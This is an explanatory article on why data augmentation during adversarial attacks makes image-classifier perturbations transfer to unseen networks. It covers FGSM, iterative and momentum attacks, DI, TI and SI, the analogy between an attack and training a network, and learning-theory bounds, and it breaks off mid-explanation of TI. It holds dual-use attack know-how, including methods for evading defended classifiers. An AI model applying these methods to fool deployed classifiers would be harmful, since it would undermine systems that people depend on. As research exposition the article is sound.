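# Data augmentation and adversarial transferability: why altering the input during an attack makes perturbations carry over to other neural networks

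## What does it mean for an adversarial example to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The change is usually too faint to confuse a person. Making one normally requires full access to the network, because the attacker has to calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the output, and companies rarely give that access to their systems. But when an adversarial example is made on one network, other networks often misclassify it too, even those with a different design and different training images. Researchers call this transferability. It lets an attacker prepare an image on a network they own and use it against one they know almost nothing about.

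Transfer often fails, and many researchers have tried to make it more reliable. Since 2018, the most common method has been to compute the attack on copies of the image that have been randomly resized, shifted, or mixed with other images. People who train neural networks alter their training images in much the same way, which is called data augmentation, to stop a network from fitting those particular images too closely. By analogy, the usual explanation of the attacks is that the altered copies stop the attacker's change from fitting one particular network too closely.

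### Budgets and success rates

The *perturbation* is the change an attacker adds to the clean image. The attacker computes it on a *surrogate*, a network they can inspect fully, and then tries it on a *victim*, which they can't inspect. An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack has to produce one chosen wrong label, the target class. Targeted attacks take more work. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of published attacks, allows 10 steps for an untargeted attack and 300 for a targeted one.

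Attacks limit the size of the perturbation, because otherwise the attacker could replace the image with a different one. This limit is called the budget and written ε. A digital colour image stores each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue) from 0 to 255, and the usual budget of 16/255 lets each number change by at most 16, so a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. The budget is written as a fraction because networks often take pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Formally, $\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the clean image, $x^{adv}$ is the perturbed one, and the left-hand side is the largest change to any single number. All the numbers can change by the full amount at once, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept to budgets of 16 or less because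 people perceive such perturbations as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

The *attack success rate* is the share of perturbed images that the victim misclassifies. It includes images that the victim would have misclassified without the perturbation, as well as images that never fooled the surrogate. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a different measure, the *fooling rate*, as the share of examples that fooled the surrogate that also fool the victim. The two measures can give rather different results for the same attack, as an example below shows.

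### How researchers found transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described both adversarial examples and their transfer. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label, and for every image they tried they found one that was hard to see. To test whether these perturbations were specific to one training run, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each. Perturbations made on one network fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and a network of the same shape trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. Random noise of about the same size caused errors on only 2 to 3% of images.

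So the perturbations did transfer, but weakly. When Szegedy and colleagues scaled the same perturbations up from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1), the two rates rose to 98% and 43%. Transfer evidently depends a great deal on the size of the perturbation, though equally strong noise still caused under 3% errors. They also took the results to suggest that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting to a particular model", although overfitting to a particular model later became the standard explanation for why transfer fails. The two claims are compatible if a perturbation can be partly general and partly specific to its surrogate.

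Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that adversarial examples also transfer between models other than neural networks. On MNIST, a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples they had made for a logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Neural networks were the hardest to fool in that comparison, with rates of 0.82% to 38.27%. The researchers also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. For each one, they made 800 queries, trained a surrogate logistic regression on the returned labels, and computed perturbations on the surrogate. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the resulting examples and Google's 88.94%. Most later work on transfer is about how well attacks succeed when the surrogate is trained without querying the target.

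### Three attacks

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss $J(x,y)$, a number that is small when the network confidently gives image $x$ its true label $y$. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. For a small perturbation $\delta$, then,

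$$J(x+\delta,y) \approx J(x,y) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(x,y).$$

Each term of the sum depends on only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise them separately. If $g_i$ is positive, push that value up by the full ε. If it's negative, push it down by the full ε. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

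$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

For example, a classifier for three-pixel images might compute the score $0.5x_1 - 0.25x_2 + 0.25x_3 - 30$, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". A cat picture with pixel values (100, 120, 80) scores 50 − 30 + 20 − 30 = 10. The gradient of the standard logistic loss is about (−0.000023, +0.000011, −0.000011). The values are tiny because the classifier is very confident, but FGSM keeps only their signs, (−, +, −). With ε = 16, FGSM changes the image to (84, 136, 64), which scores 42 − 34 + 16 − 30 = −6, so the classifier now labels the cat picture "dog".

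There are eight ways to move three pixels by 16 up or down, and in this example only that one flips the label. FGSM finds it with a single gradient and no search. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the method is exact for a linear classifier, where the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Here ε is 16 and the absolute weights of the three pixels sum to 1, so the score moves by 16. With 150,528 values, the sum can be very large even when every weight is small, which is how they explain why invisible perturbations do so much damage.

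The toy example also shows that transfer depends on the signs of the victim's weights. Suppose a victim has weights (0.4, −0.3, 0.2) and gives the clean cat a score of 8. All three signs match the surrogate's, so the same perturbation lowers the score by 16 × 0.9 = 14.4, to −6.4, and fools the victim. If the last weight is −0.4 instead and the clean score is still 8, changing the third pixel raises the score, so the whole perturbation lowers it only to 3.2 and the attack fails. Something like the first case happens with real data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, shows two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different subsets of MNIST and so have similar adversarial examples.

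Deep networks aren't linear, and a gradient computed at the clean image may be badly wrong 16 units away. The obvious repair is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the basic iterative method, and most later papers call it I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\}.$$

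Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. A common choice for T steps is α = ε/T, which gives 1.6 per step when ε = 16 and T = 10. With this choice, the image can't leave the budget.

The momentum version, MI-FGSM, comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It steps along a running total of past gradients in place of the latest one:

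$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The total starts at zero. Raw gradients vary a lot in size from step to step, so the division puts them all on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step. At μ = 0 the method is plain I-FGSM. At μ = 1, roughly where Dong and colleagues found the best transfer, the total is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far. If the scaled gradient for one pixel value over four steps is +3, −1, +3, −1 in some arbitrary unit, I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up, down, and it ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running total is 3, 2, 5, 4, which is always positive, so MI-FGSM moves the value up four times, by 6.4 altogether.

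### The puzzle

Both of these attacks optimise harder than plain FGSM, but I-FGSM mostly doesn't transfer better. The table gives success rates for ten-step attacks (one step for FGSM) at a budget of 16. The ResNet-50 and VGG-16 figures come from Wang and colleagues, and the Inception figures from Dong and colleagues. The four models are well-known image classifiers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 (victim) | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 (victim) |
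|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 100.0% | 22.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 100.0% | 48.8% |

On ResNet-50, going from one step to ten roughly doubles the success rate on the surrogate and costs 18.1 percentage points on the victim. Momentum wins back those points and a few more, with no loss on the surrogate. (It's odd that FGSM does better on VGG-16 than on the network it used for its gradient. VGG-16 may just be easier to upset, and some of those images may be ones it gets wrong anyway.)

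Wang and colleagues interpret the I-FGSM row as overfitting, as does nearly everyone else. A network overfits when it does noticeably better on its training images than on new ones because it has learned details that happen to hold only in the training set. Similarly, I-FGSM's perturbations fool the surrogate 99.6% of the time but another network only 36.5% of the time. Dong and colleagues suggest what the details might be in this case. Different networks draw similar boundaries between classes, but each also has small, odd regions where it makes errors that the others don't. I-FGSM greedily follows the surrogate's gradient into the nearest such region, which the victim doesn't share, while a single FGSM step is too coarse to find one.

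Their best evidence comes from attacking Inception-v3 with 1 to 10 steps and testing the resulting images on three other networks. As the number of steps increased, I-FGSM's success on those networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Similarly, when a network trains for too long, its error on new data can rise while its training error stays low.

The effect is less clear-cut than the word "overfitting" suggests. The idea goes back at least to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which offered overfitting as "one possible explanation" for why iterative attacks transfer less well, but didn't study it further. The paper made perturbations on one Inception-v3 network (the surrogate) and tested them on another with a different random initialization (the victim). Among images that had fooled the surrogate, FGSM transferred 56% of the time and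 I-FGSM 46%. Across all images, the gap nearly disappeared, with victim error rates of 52% and 51%. FGSM had fooled the surrogate on fewer images, presumably the easy ones, which transfer well. The gap did remain when an error meant that the correct label was missing from the victim's top five guesses (28% against 17%).

Dong and colleagues' data have neither counting problem, because they kept only images that all their networks classified correctly and counted every one of them. I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM in 10 of their 12 pairings of ordinarily trained networks and better in the other two, both of which had Inception-v3 as the victim. So the effect looks real, but it varies from pair to pair and can reverse.

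Perturbation size could also account for a fair part of the gap in transfer between FGSM and I-FGSM, which people attribute to overfitting. FGSM moves practically every pixel value by the full 16. I-FGSM's steps partly cancel when the gradient changes sign, as with the pixel above that ended where it began, so its perturbations are smaller overall. Larger perturbations transfer better, as Szegedy and colleagues saw when they scaled theirs up. Dong and colleagues mention in passing that momentum may help partly by making the perturbation larger. Size can't explain everything, since an FGSM perturbation is already about as large as the budget allows and MI-FGSM still beats it by 20.6 points on Inception-v4.

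### Augmentation and adversarial training

If the problem is overfitting, ordinary training already has a standard remedy, data augmentation, which adds shifted, cropped or mirrored copies of the training images and keeps their labels the same. A cat moved ten pixels to the left is still a cat, so a network that relies on the exact position of an ear will misclassify some of these copies, and training will push it towards features that survive the shift. Szegedy and colleagues noted that the image classifiers of 2013 were already trained this way, but considered the method inefficient because the altered copies of an image are so similar and come from the same distribution throughout training.

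They wanted to train on adversarial examples instead, a method called *adversarial training*. While the network learns, the trainer keeps making new adversarial examples against its current weights and mixes them into the training images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that ordinary augmentation uses changes the network is likely to meet in use, while adversarial training uses changes that would almost never occur naturally but that expose the network's mistakes. Their one-step attack, FGSM, needs little computation, which made adversarial training practical. On MNIST, adversarial training cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

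The protection may not extend to other kinds of attack. Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and trained on one-step examples. At a budget of 16, accuracy under a one-step attack rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points. Under an iterative attack that aimed for the least likely label, however, accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network.

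Adversarial training also changes how perturbations transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Perturbations from the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while perturbations from the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. The difference may only mean that the ordinary network was easier to fool.

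## In what sense is making a perturbation like training a network?

Saying that a perturbation overfits to its surrogate compares an attack to a training run. Dong and colleagues drew this comparison in the closing discussion of their momentum paper. They suggested that an attacker in effect "trains" an adversarial example, using networks as the training data, so fooling a new network corresponds to classifying a new image correctly. They offered this as a way to explain why two techniques had worked. Momentum is also used to train networks, and attacking several surrogates at once is like training on more data. In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) used the comparison to design attacks, by taking techniques that help networks generalise and finding their counterparts in the attack.

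### The mapping

Lin and colleagues match the two procedures as follows.

| Training a network | Making a perturbation |
|---|---|
| The weights that training adjusts | The perturbed image |
| Training data | The surrogate |
| Test data | The victims |
| Generalisation to new images | Transfer to new networks |
| Data augmentation | "Model augmentation" (extra networks) |

Written out, the resemblance is close. Let $J_f(x,y)$ be the loss of network $f$ on image $x$ with true label $y$. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ images, and an attack looks for the pixel values that maximise the average loss over $N$ networks:

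$$\min_{\text{weights of } f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_f(x_i,y_i), \qquad\qquad \max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} J_{f_k}(x^{adv},y).$$

Training adjusts the network and keeps the images fixed, while an attack adjusts the image and keeps the network fixed. Both optimize a sum of losses, taken over the training images in training and over altered copies of the input in the attack. Both can do well on that sum by exploiting quirks of those particular images or copies, which may not help with the new images or other networks that the procedure is meant to work on.

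Most attacks have N = 1, so the formula suggests that adding surrogates should help, as adding training images does. Dong and colleagues took four ordinarily trained networks, attacked three of them together with I-FGSM, and tested the result on the fourth. Averaging the three losses, as the formula prescribes, gave success rates of 40.1% to 63.1%, depending on which network they held out. The best single surrogate reached only 22.8% to 37.8% against the same victims. (Averaging the networks' raw class scores before computing a loss did better still, at 43.5% to 72.1%, so the literal counterpart of training on more data isn't the best version of the attack.)

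### How altering an image adds a network

Extra surrogates are expensive if the attacker has to train them. Lin and colleagues point out a cheap substitute. Suppose $T$ is some alteration of the image, such as a shift. Then $f(T(x))$ is the output of $f$ on the altered image, but it's also the output, on the unaltered image, of a different network: the one that first applies $T$ and then runs $f$. Mathematicians write this network as $f \circ T$. The two descriptions give the same loss,

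$$J_f(T(x),y) = J_{f\circ T}(x,y),$$

so an attack that averages its loss over several altered copies of one image is also an attack on several networks at once. This is what Lin and colleagues call model augmentation. In training, altering an image adds an image to the training set. In an attack the networks are the training set, and altering the image adds a network.

The three-pixel classifier from the previous section shows that the new network is different. The original classifier $f$ computes $0.5x_1 - 0.25x_2 + 0.25x_3 - 30$. Let $T$ move every pixel one place to the left and bring the first pixel round to the end. Then $f \circ T$ computes $0.25x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.25x_3 - 30$, and it gives the cat picture (100, 120, 80) a score of 35 instead of 10. An attacker should push the pixels in the directions (−, +, −) to lower the original score and (−, −, +) to lower the new one. Only the first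 pixel has a direction that lowers both, so an attack that must fool both networks has to rely on it.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, had already built an attack that randomly resizes the image, and they justified it without appealing to extra networks. They observed that transformations that preserve the label, such as resizing and cropping, stop networks from overfitting during training, and that simple transformations often make adversarial examples harmless. They call an adversarial image that stops working when resized a "hard example" for the attacker. In network training, hard examples are the ones the network still gets wrong, and they are useful because the network can still learn from them. The attacker should therefore compute gradients on transformed images, where the attack can still improve.

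Not every later paper applies either argument to augmentation. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) cite Lin and colleagues' mapping to explain why momentum helps, but say only that augmentation keeps adversarial examples from overfitting to the surrogate.

### The loss-preserving condition

Lin and colleagues require the alteration $T$ to be *loss-preserving*, which means that $J_f(T(x),y) \approx J_f(x,y)$ for any input $x$. Otherwise $f \circ T$ may be a bad classifier, and therefore a poor stand-in for a victim.

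Suppose $T$ halves every pixel value. The cat picture becomes (50, 60, 40) and scores 25 − 15 + 10 − 30 = −10, so the three-pixel classifier labels it a dog before any attack, and the loss jumps from about 0.00005 to 10. Although this copy is already misclassified, it still affects the attack, and far too much. The gradient of the logistic loss is almost zero when a classifier is confidently right but not when it is confidently wrong, so the gradient from the dimmed copy is about 11,000 times larger than the one from the original. Lin and colleagues add up the raw gradients of all their copies before each step, so one bad copy could outweigh the rest. This does no harm in the example because both gradients have the same signs, but in a deep network the signs may differ.

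Real image classifiers tolerate dimming much better than this toy. Lin and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and measured the average loss of four networks. The loss stayed roughly level for factors between 0.1 and 1.3, and their scaling attack relies on this. The attack's dimmest copy uses a factor of 1/16 (0.0625), which is below the range they tested. They don't know why the loss stays level, but suggest that batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, may be responsible.

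They ran this check on clean images, but the definition covers any input. If $f$ and $f \circ T$ also had nearly the same loss on every perturbed image within the budget, any image that maximised one loss would nearly maximise the other, and the extra network would add almost nothing. So a useful $T$ has to preserve the loss on clean images and change it on at least some perturbed ones. Those perturbed images are the hard examples of Xie and colleagues, which fool $f$ but stop working after the transformation, so the two justifications depend on each other.

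### What the analogy predicts

Augmentation makes training images harder to fit, so it often raises a network's training error while lowering its test error. By analogy, altering the input during an attack may lower success on the surrogate while raising it on victims. Xie and colleagues tested this on seven networks, four ordinary and three adversarially trained. Each time, they attacked six together and held out the seventh, with a perturbation budget of 15. With Inception-v3 held out, random resizing cut I-FGSM's success on the attacked networks from 96.6% to 88.9% and raised it on Inception-v3 from 43.7% to 69.9%. In the other six cases, success fell by 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points on the attacked networks and rose by 19.9 to 31.5 points on the held-out network.

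They also varied the probability that the attack used a transformed image instead of the original. As this probability rose from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded less often on the networks used to make the perturbation and more often on the held-out ones. At 1, the attack never uses the original image, so in Lin and colleagues' analogy, the surrogate with untransformed input is no longer in the perturbation's training set.

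The analogy predicts this, but success on the surrogates may also fall because fooling networks on many versions of an image is harder, and the attack may not finish in the steps it has. Xie and colleagues were able to raise success on the surrogates again by using more steps or smaller ones. With only one surrogate, success on it often doesn't fall. When Inception-v3 was the only surrogate, I-FGSM fooled it 99.9% of the time with or without resizing, while resizing raised its success on Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%.

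If augmentation prevents overfitting, extra steps should also stop hurting transfer. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of steps from 15 to 31 with random resizing, the success rate kept rising on both attacked and held-out networks. When Dong and colleagues added steps to plain I-FGSM, its perturbations transferred less well. The comparison is imperfect because Dong and colleagues attacked a single surrogate, while Xie and colleagues attacked six.

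The analogy also implies that variety among the copies should help. A copy that is almost identical to the original yields a network almost identical to $f$, so adding it is like putting the same photograph in the training set twice.

If making a perturbation is like training a network, whatever helps training should also help attacks. Lin and colleagues tested this with Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a version of momentum that computes each gradient a little further along the current path. Perturbations from Inception-v3 transferred better with it than with ordinary momentum at the same number of steps. But people mostly value Nesterov's method because it speeds up training, and faster optimisation isn't the same as better generalisation. I-FGSM, for example, optimises better than FGSM but usually transfers worse. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, which are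 also used in training, and found that resizing with padding transferred best.

### Where the analogy is weak

Making a perturbation on one surrogate is like training a network on one example. A network trained on a single photograph would learn almost nothing about other photographs, yet perturbations made on a single surrogate often fool other networks. Networks trained for the same task must therefore resemble each other far more than photographs do, and this similarity largely makes up for the small sample.

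Ma and colleagues made perturbations transfer better without adding a second surrogate to the attack. They trained their surrogate for one more pass through its training images, so that its predictions came closer to those of another, independently trained network, and then attacked the adjusted surrogate alone. The perturbation's training set still consisted of one network, but that network was more typical. The adjustment also made the surrogate's loss change more smoothly from one image to the next, which may be why transfer improved.

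A deeper problem is that victims aren't random draws from the networks that $T$ produces. Training augmentations are based on knowledge of new photographs, such as that cats appear in different positions. For the same reasoning to apply to attacks, we would need to know that VGG-16 behaves like ResNet-50 given a shifted image, and there is no obvious reason to believe that. Every $f \circ T$ has the weights of $f$ and any quirk of $f$ that survives the alteration.

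Xie and colleagues hypothesized that networks trained on the same images may have similarly structured boundaries between classes, so a perturbation that still fools a network after small transformations of the image may also fool other networks. They left this for future work. Alternatively, averaging over altered copies might help only by smoothing the gradient, in which case the copies needn't resemble other networks.

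### Attempts at a proof

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, put the analogy into the language of learning theory. They assume that surrogates and victims come from one distribution of trained networks. Let $L_P(x)$ be the average loss on image $x$ over that whole distribution, and $L_E(x)$ the average over the attacker's $N$ surrogates. If $x^*$ is the image within the budget with the highest $L_P$, the *transferability error* of an adversarial example is

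$$TE = L_P(x^*) - L_P(x^{adv}).$$

It is zero when no allowed image would do better against the whole distribution. The attacker can't compute $L_P$ and maximises $L_E$ instead, so $L_E(x^{adv}) \ge L_E(x^*)$. Adding that non-negative difference to the error gives

$$TE \le \big[L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)\big] + \big[L_E(x^{adv}) - L_P(x^{adv})\big] \le 2\,\sup_x |L_P(x) - L_E(x)|,$$

where the supremum is the largest gap over all images. Learning theorists bound generalisation error in the same way, with networks and images in each other's places. The step does assume that the attacker has found the highest surrogate loss within the budget, which ten steps of I-FGSM can't guarantee.

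The definition also counts loss, which isn't the same as the number of victims fooled. For example, three victims might classify by the sign of their output, with a true label of 1 and a squared loss. If they each output −0.4, all three are wrong and the average loss is 1.96. If they output 0.2, −0.4 and −1, the first is right, but the average loss is 2.2, so the transferability error is lower. Yao and colleagues prove that, for a given average output, more variance between networks always lowers the error, and they recommend diverse surrogates partly for that reason. In their experiments with increasing numbers of steps, the variance was only about a tenth of the loss.

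Their main theorem bounds the error in terms of $N$. When the surrogates are independent, it says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$TE \le 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{36\beta^2}{N}\ln\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{\delta}}.$$

Here β is the largest value the loss can take. The usual cross-entropy loss has no largest value, so it would need a cap. If each surrogate is labelled plus or minus at random, $\mathcal{R}_N$ measures how well, on average, a single input can produce a high loss on the plus networks and a low loss on the minus ones. For standard fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that $\mathcal{R}_N$ is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{N}$, and that the constant is smaller when the weights are smaller.

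More surrogates and simpler ones therefore tighten the bound, much as more data and simpler models do in learning theory, and Yao and colleagues take this as support for the analogy. But at 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is about 13β for one surrogate. The error can never exceed β, so the theorem gives no useful limit until $N$ passes 170. The largest ensemble in their experiments had 18 networks, for which the term is still about 3β.

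Attack success rose as the ensemble grew, on two datasets of small greyscale images and one of small colour photographs. But the first networks added were fully connected and the later ones were convolutional, like the victim, a ResNet-18. Some of the gain may have come from surrogates that were more like the victim.

Another bound in the same paper can be informative even for a single surrogate. It uses the mutual information $I$ between the surrogate's weights and the adversarial example, which is how much someone could learn about the surrogate by studying the example. This is close to a formal definition of overfitting to the surrogate. With $N = 1$, the average gap between the loss on the surrogate and the loss across the distribution is at most about $\beta\sqrt{I/2}$. The bound is informative only if $I$ is below 2 natural units, or about three bits, which is barely enough to tell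 eight equally likely surrogates apart. A perturbation with 150,528 values very probably carries more information about the surrogate than that. Even a small gap wouldn't guarantee transfer, because random noise carries no information about the surrogate and has no gap, but it hardly fools any network.

Even with augmentation, the main theorem doesn't guarantee transfer to separately trained victims, because $f \circ T_1, f \circ T_2, \ldots$ all share the weights of $f$. The general version of the theorem includes a penalty for dependence between surrogates, and here the dependence is about as strong as it can be. The copies are independent if we treat $f$ as fixed and only $T$ as random, and the attacker can then shrink the square-root term by making $N$ as large as they like. But $L_P$ is then an average over altered versions of $f$, so the theorem would guarantee transfer only to other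 altered versions of the surrogate. A guarantee for separately trained victims needs more draws of $f$ itself, which altering the image doesn't supply.

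## How do the resizing, translation and scaling attacks work?

Most work on augmentation during an attack builds on three methods from 2018 and 2019. Diverse inputs (DI) randomly resizes the image, the translation-invariant attack (TI) shifts it, and the scale-invariant attack (SI) dims it. Each slightly modifies MI-FGSM, the momentum attack, and attackers often combine all three.

### The shared procedure

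Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, describe a general procedure that covers all of them. The attacker starts with the clean image and a running total of zero, then repeats these steps, usually ten times:

1. Make $m$ altered copies $D_1(x_t), \ldots, D_m(x_t)$ of the current perturbed image $x_t$.
2. For each copy, calculate how the surrogate's loss would change with each pixel value of $x_t$, and average the $m$ gradients.
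3. Rescale the average and add it to μ times the running total.
4. Move every pixel value by α, up or down according to the sign of the total.
5. Clip any value that has left the budget.

In symbols, the average in step 2 is

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_t} J(D_i(x_t),y).$$

Steps 3 to 5 are the same as in MI-FGSM, except that $\bar g$ replaces the single gradient. If the only copy is the unaltered image, the whole procedure is identical to MI-FGSM.

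The attacker discards the copies after each step, and the victim receives the original image plus a perturbation, at its normal size, position and brightness. This is why step 2 uses the gradient with respect to $x_t$ and not the copy, because the attacker has to trace each pixel of the copy back to where it came from. If a copy is shifted one pixel to the right, the gradient at its seventh pixel applies to the sixth pixel of $x_t$. Deep-learning software does this automatically, provided the alteration is differentiable. Calculating gradients takes nearly all the running time, so an attack with five copies takes about five times as long as MI-FGSM.

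### Expectation over transformation

The idea of optimising over altered copies came from people with a different problem. Adversarial images often stop working when someone prints them and photographs them from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted physical objects that would fool a classifier from almost any viewpoint. Their method, *expectation over transformation*, chooses a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of alterations and looks for the input $x'$ that does best on average:

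$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\log P(c \mid t(x'))\big].$$

Here $P(c \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the network assigns to the target class $c$ after alteration $t$. The full formula also subtracts a penalty for visible changes. The attack can't calculate this average exactly, so it estimates it from new random alterations at each step. For solid objects, each alteration is a computer rendering from a random viewpoint, and each step uses 40 renderings. Because rendering is slow, the attack can reuse up to 32 of them from the previous step.

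Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern optimised for the class "rifle" and took 100 photographs of it. Inception-v3 classified 82 of them as a rifle and 2 as a turtle. It classified a baseball optimised for "espresso" as espresso in 59 photographs and as some other wrong class in another 31.

They had also used Inception-v3 to make the patterns, so this isn't transfer between networks, but it is a kind of generalisation because real cameras, printers and lighting only roughly matched the simulated ones. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of alterations generally requires a larger perturbation. They could relax their penalty to allow this, but transfer attacks have a fixed limit on perturbation size, so an attacker can't keep widening the range without a trade-off.

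Gu and colleagues write the transfer attacks with the same kind of average over transformations that Athalye and colleagues use, and the mathematics is nearly identical. The methods differ mostly in purpose. Athalye and colleagues chose alterations that their objects would encounter, while the transfer attacks use alterations that the attacked network may never apply.

### Diverse inputs: random resizing and padding

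The DI attack of Xie and colleagues takes a 299 by 299 pixel image and, with probability $p = 0.5$, resizes it to a random width of 299 to 329 pixels and adds black padding at random around the edges to make a 330 by 330 square. Otherwise, it leaves the image unchanged. These alterations are mild, since the picture grows by at most 10% and the padding never covers more than about 18% of the result.

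Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021) explain why the range of sizes is so narrow in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting*. DI feeds the surrogate a copy of the image that is larger than its normal input. This shifts the surrogate's output, and a much larger copy would shift it too far. Their version shrinks each enlarged copy back to 299 by 299, so they can use much larger sizes and transform the image every time.

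DI draws only one copy per step ($m = 1$). Xie and colleagues list this among the differences from expectation over transformation, which averages within each step. The difference is smaller than it sounds. With momentum and μ = 1, DI averages across steps instead, because the running total adds up the gradients from every copy so far. Even without momentum, the perturbation is a sum of steps calculated on different copies.

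The original experiment used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all the tested networks classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 15. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, I-FGSM succeeded 14.8% of the time. DI alone raised this to 35.5%, momentum alone to 36.6%, and both together to 63.9%. The combined gain slightly exceeds the sum of the separate gains, so DI and momentum probably help in different ways. DI also helped the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is outside the FGSM family and searches for a small perturbation by ordinary optimisation. Its success rate on the same pair rose from 5.7% to 16.8%.

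Adversarially trained networks were much harder to fool. Xie and colleagues tested three whose training had included adversarial examples made on other networks, as in a transfer attack. Examples made on Inception-v3 fooled them 4.7% to 8.9% of the time with momentum alone and 7.0% to 14.3% with DI and momentum. Examples made on ResNet-152 with DI and momentum fooled them 19.0% to 35.2% of the time.

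Raising the probability $p$ makes the attack succeed more often on the victim but less often on the surrogates. When $p$ was small, raising it increased success on the held-out network a lot and reduced success on the six attacked networks only a little. Xie and colleagues recommend $p = 1$ against a victim unlike any known network, and an intermediate value if the victim may resemble one of the surrogates.

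They also reran a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, in which some teams had submitted attacks and others defences. DI with momentum fooled the six victims 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for momentum alone, which had won the competition. Three of the victims were also surrogates, and both attacks fooled those more than 90% of the time. On the other three, which were the top defences, adding DI raised the average from 35.7% to 51.4%. The largest gain, from 45.7% to 69.8%, was against a defence that itself randomly resizes and pads its input. Against the winning defence, which removes noise with a separate network, the rate rose only from 14.9% to 20.0%. So some of DI's success in this test came from optimising the perturbation against the same alteration the victim makes, much as Athalye and colleagues optimised theirs against changes in camera angle.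 That can't explain the gains on ordinary victims, which don't resize anything.

### Translation invariance: from shifted copies to a blurred gradient

TI was designed for defended victims from the start. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, several of whom had worked on the momentum attack, mapped which parts of an image mattered most to different classifiers. Ordinary networks relied on similar regions, and defended networks relied on different ones. A perturbation made on one ordinary surrogate, they reasoned, depends too much on that surrogate's regions. To weaken this dependence, they maximise a weighted sum of losses over shifted copies:

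$$\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_s w_s\, J(T_s(x^{adv}),y),$$

where $T_s$ shifts the image by $s$ and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. Done literally, this is expensive. Shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction make 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and so 225 gradients per step. Dong and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only one.

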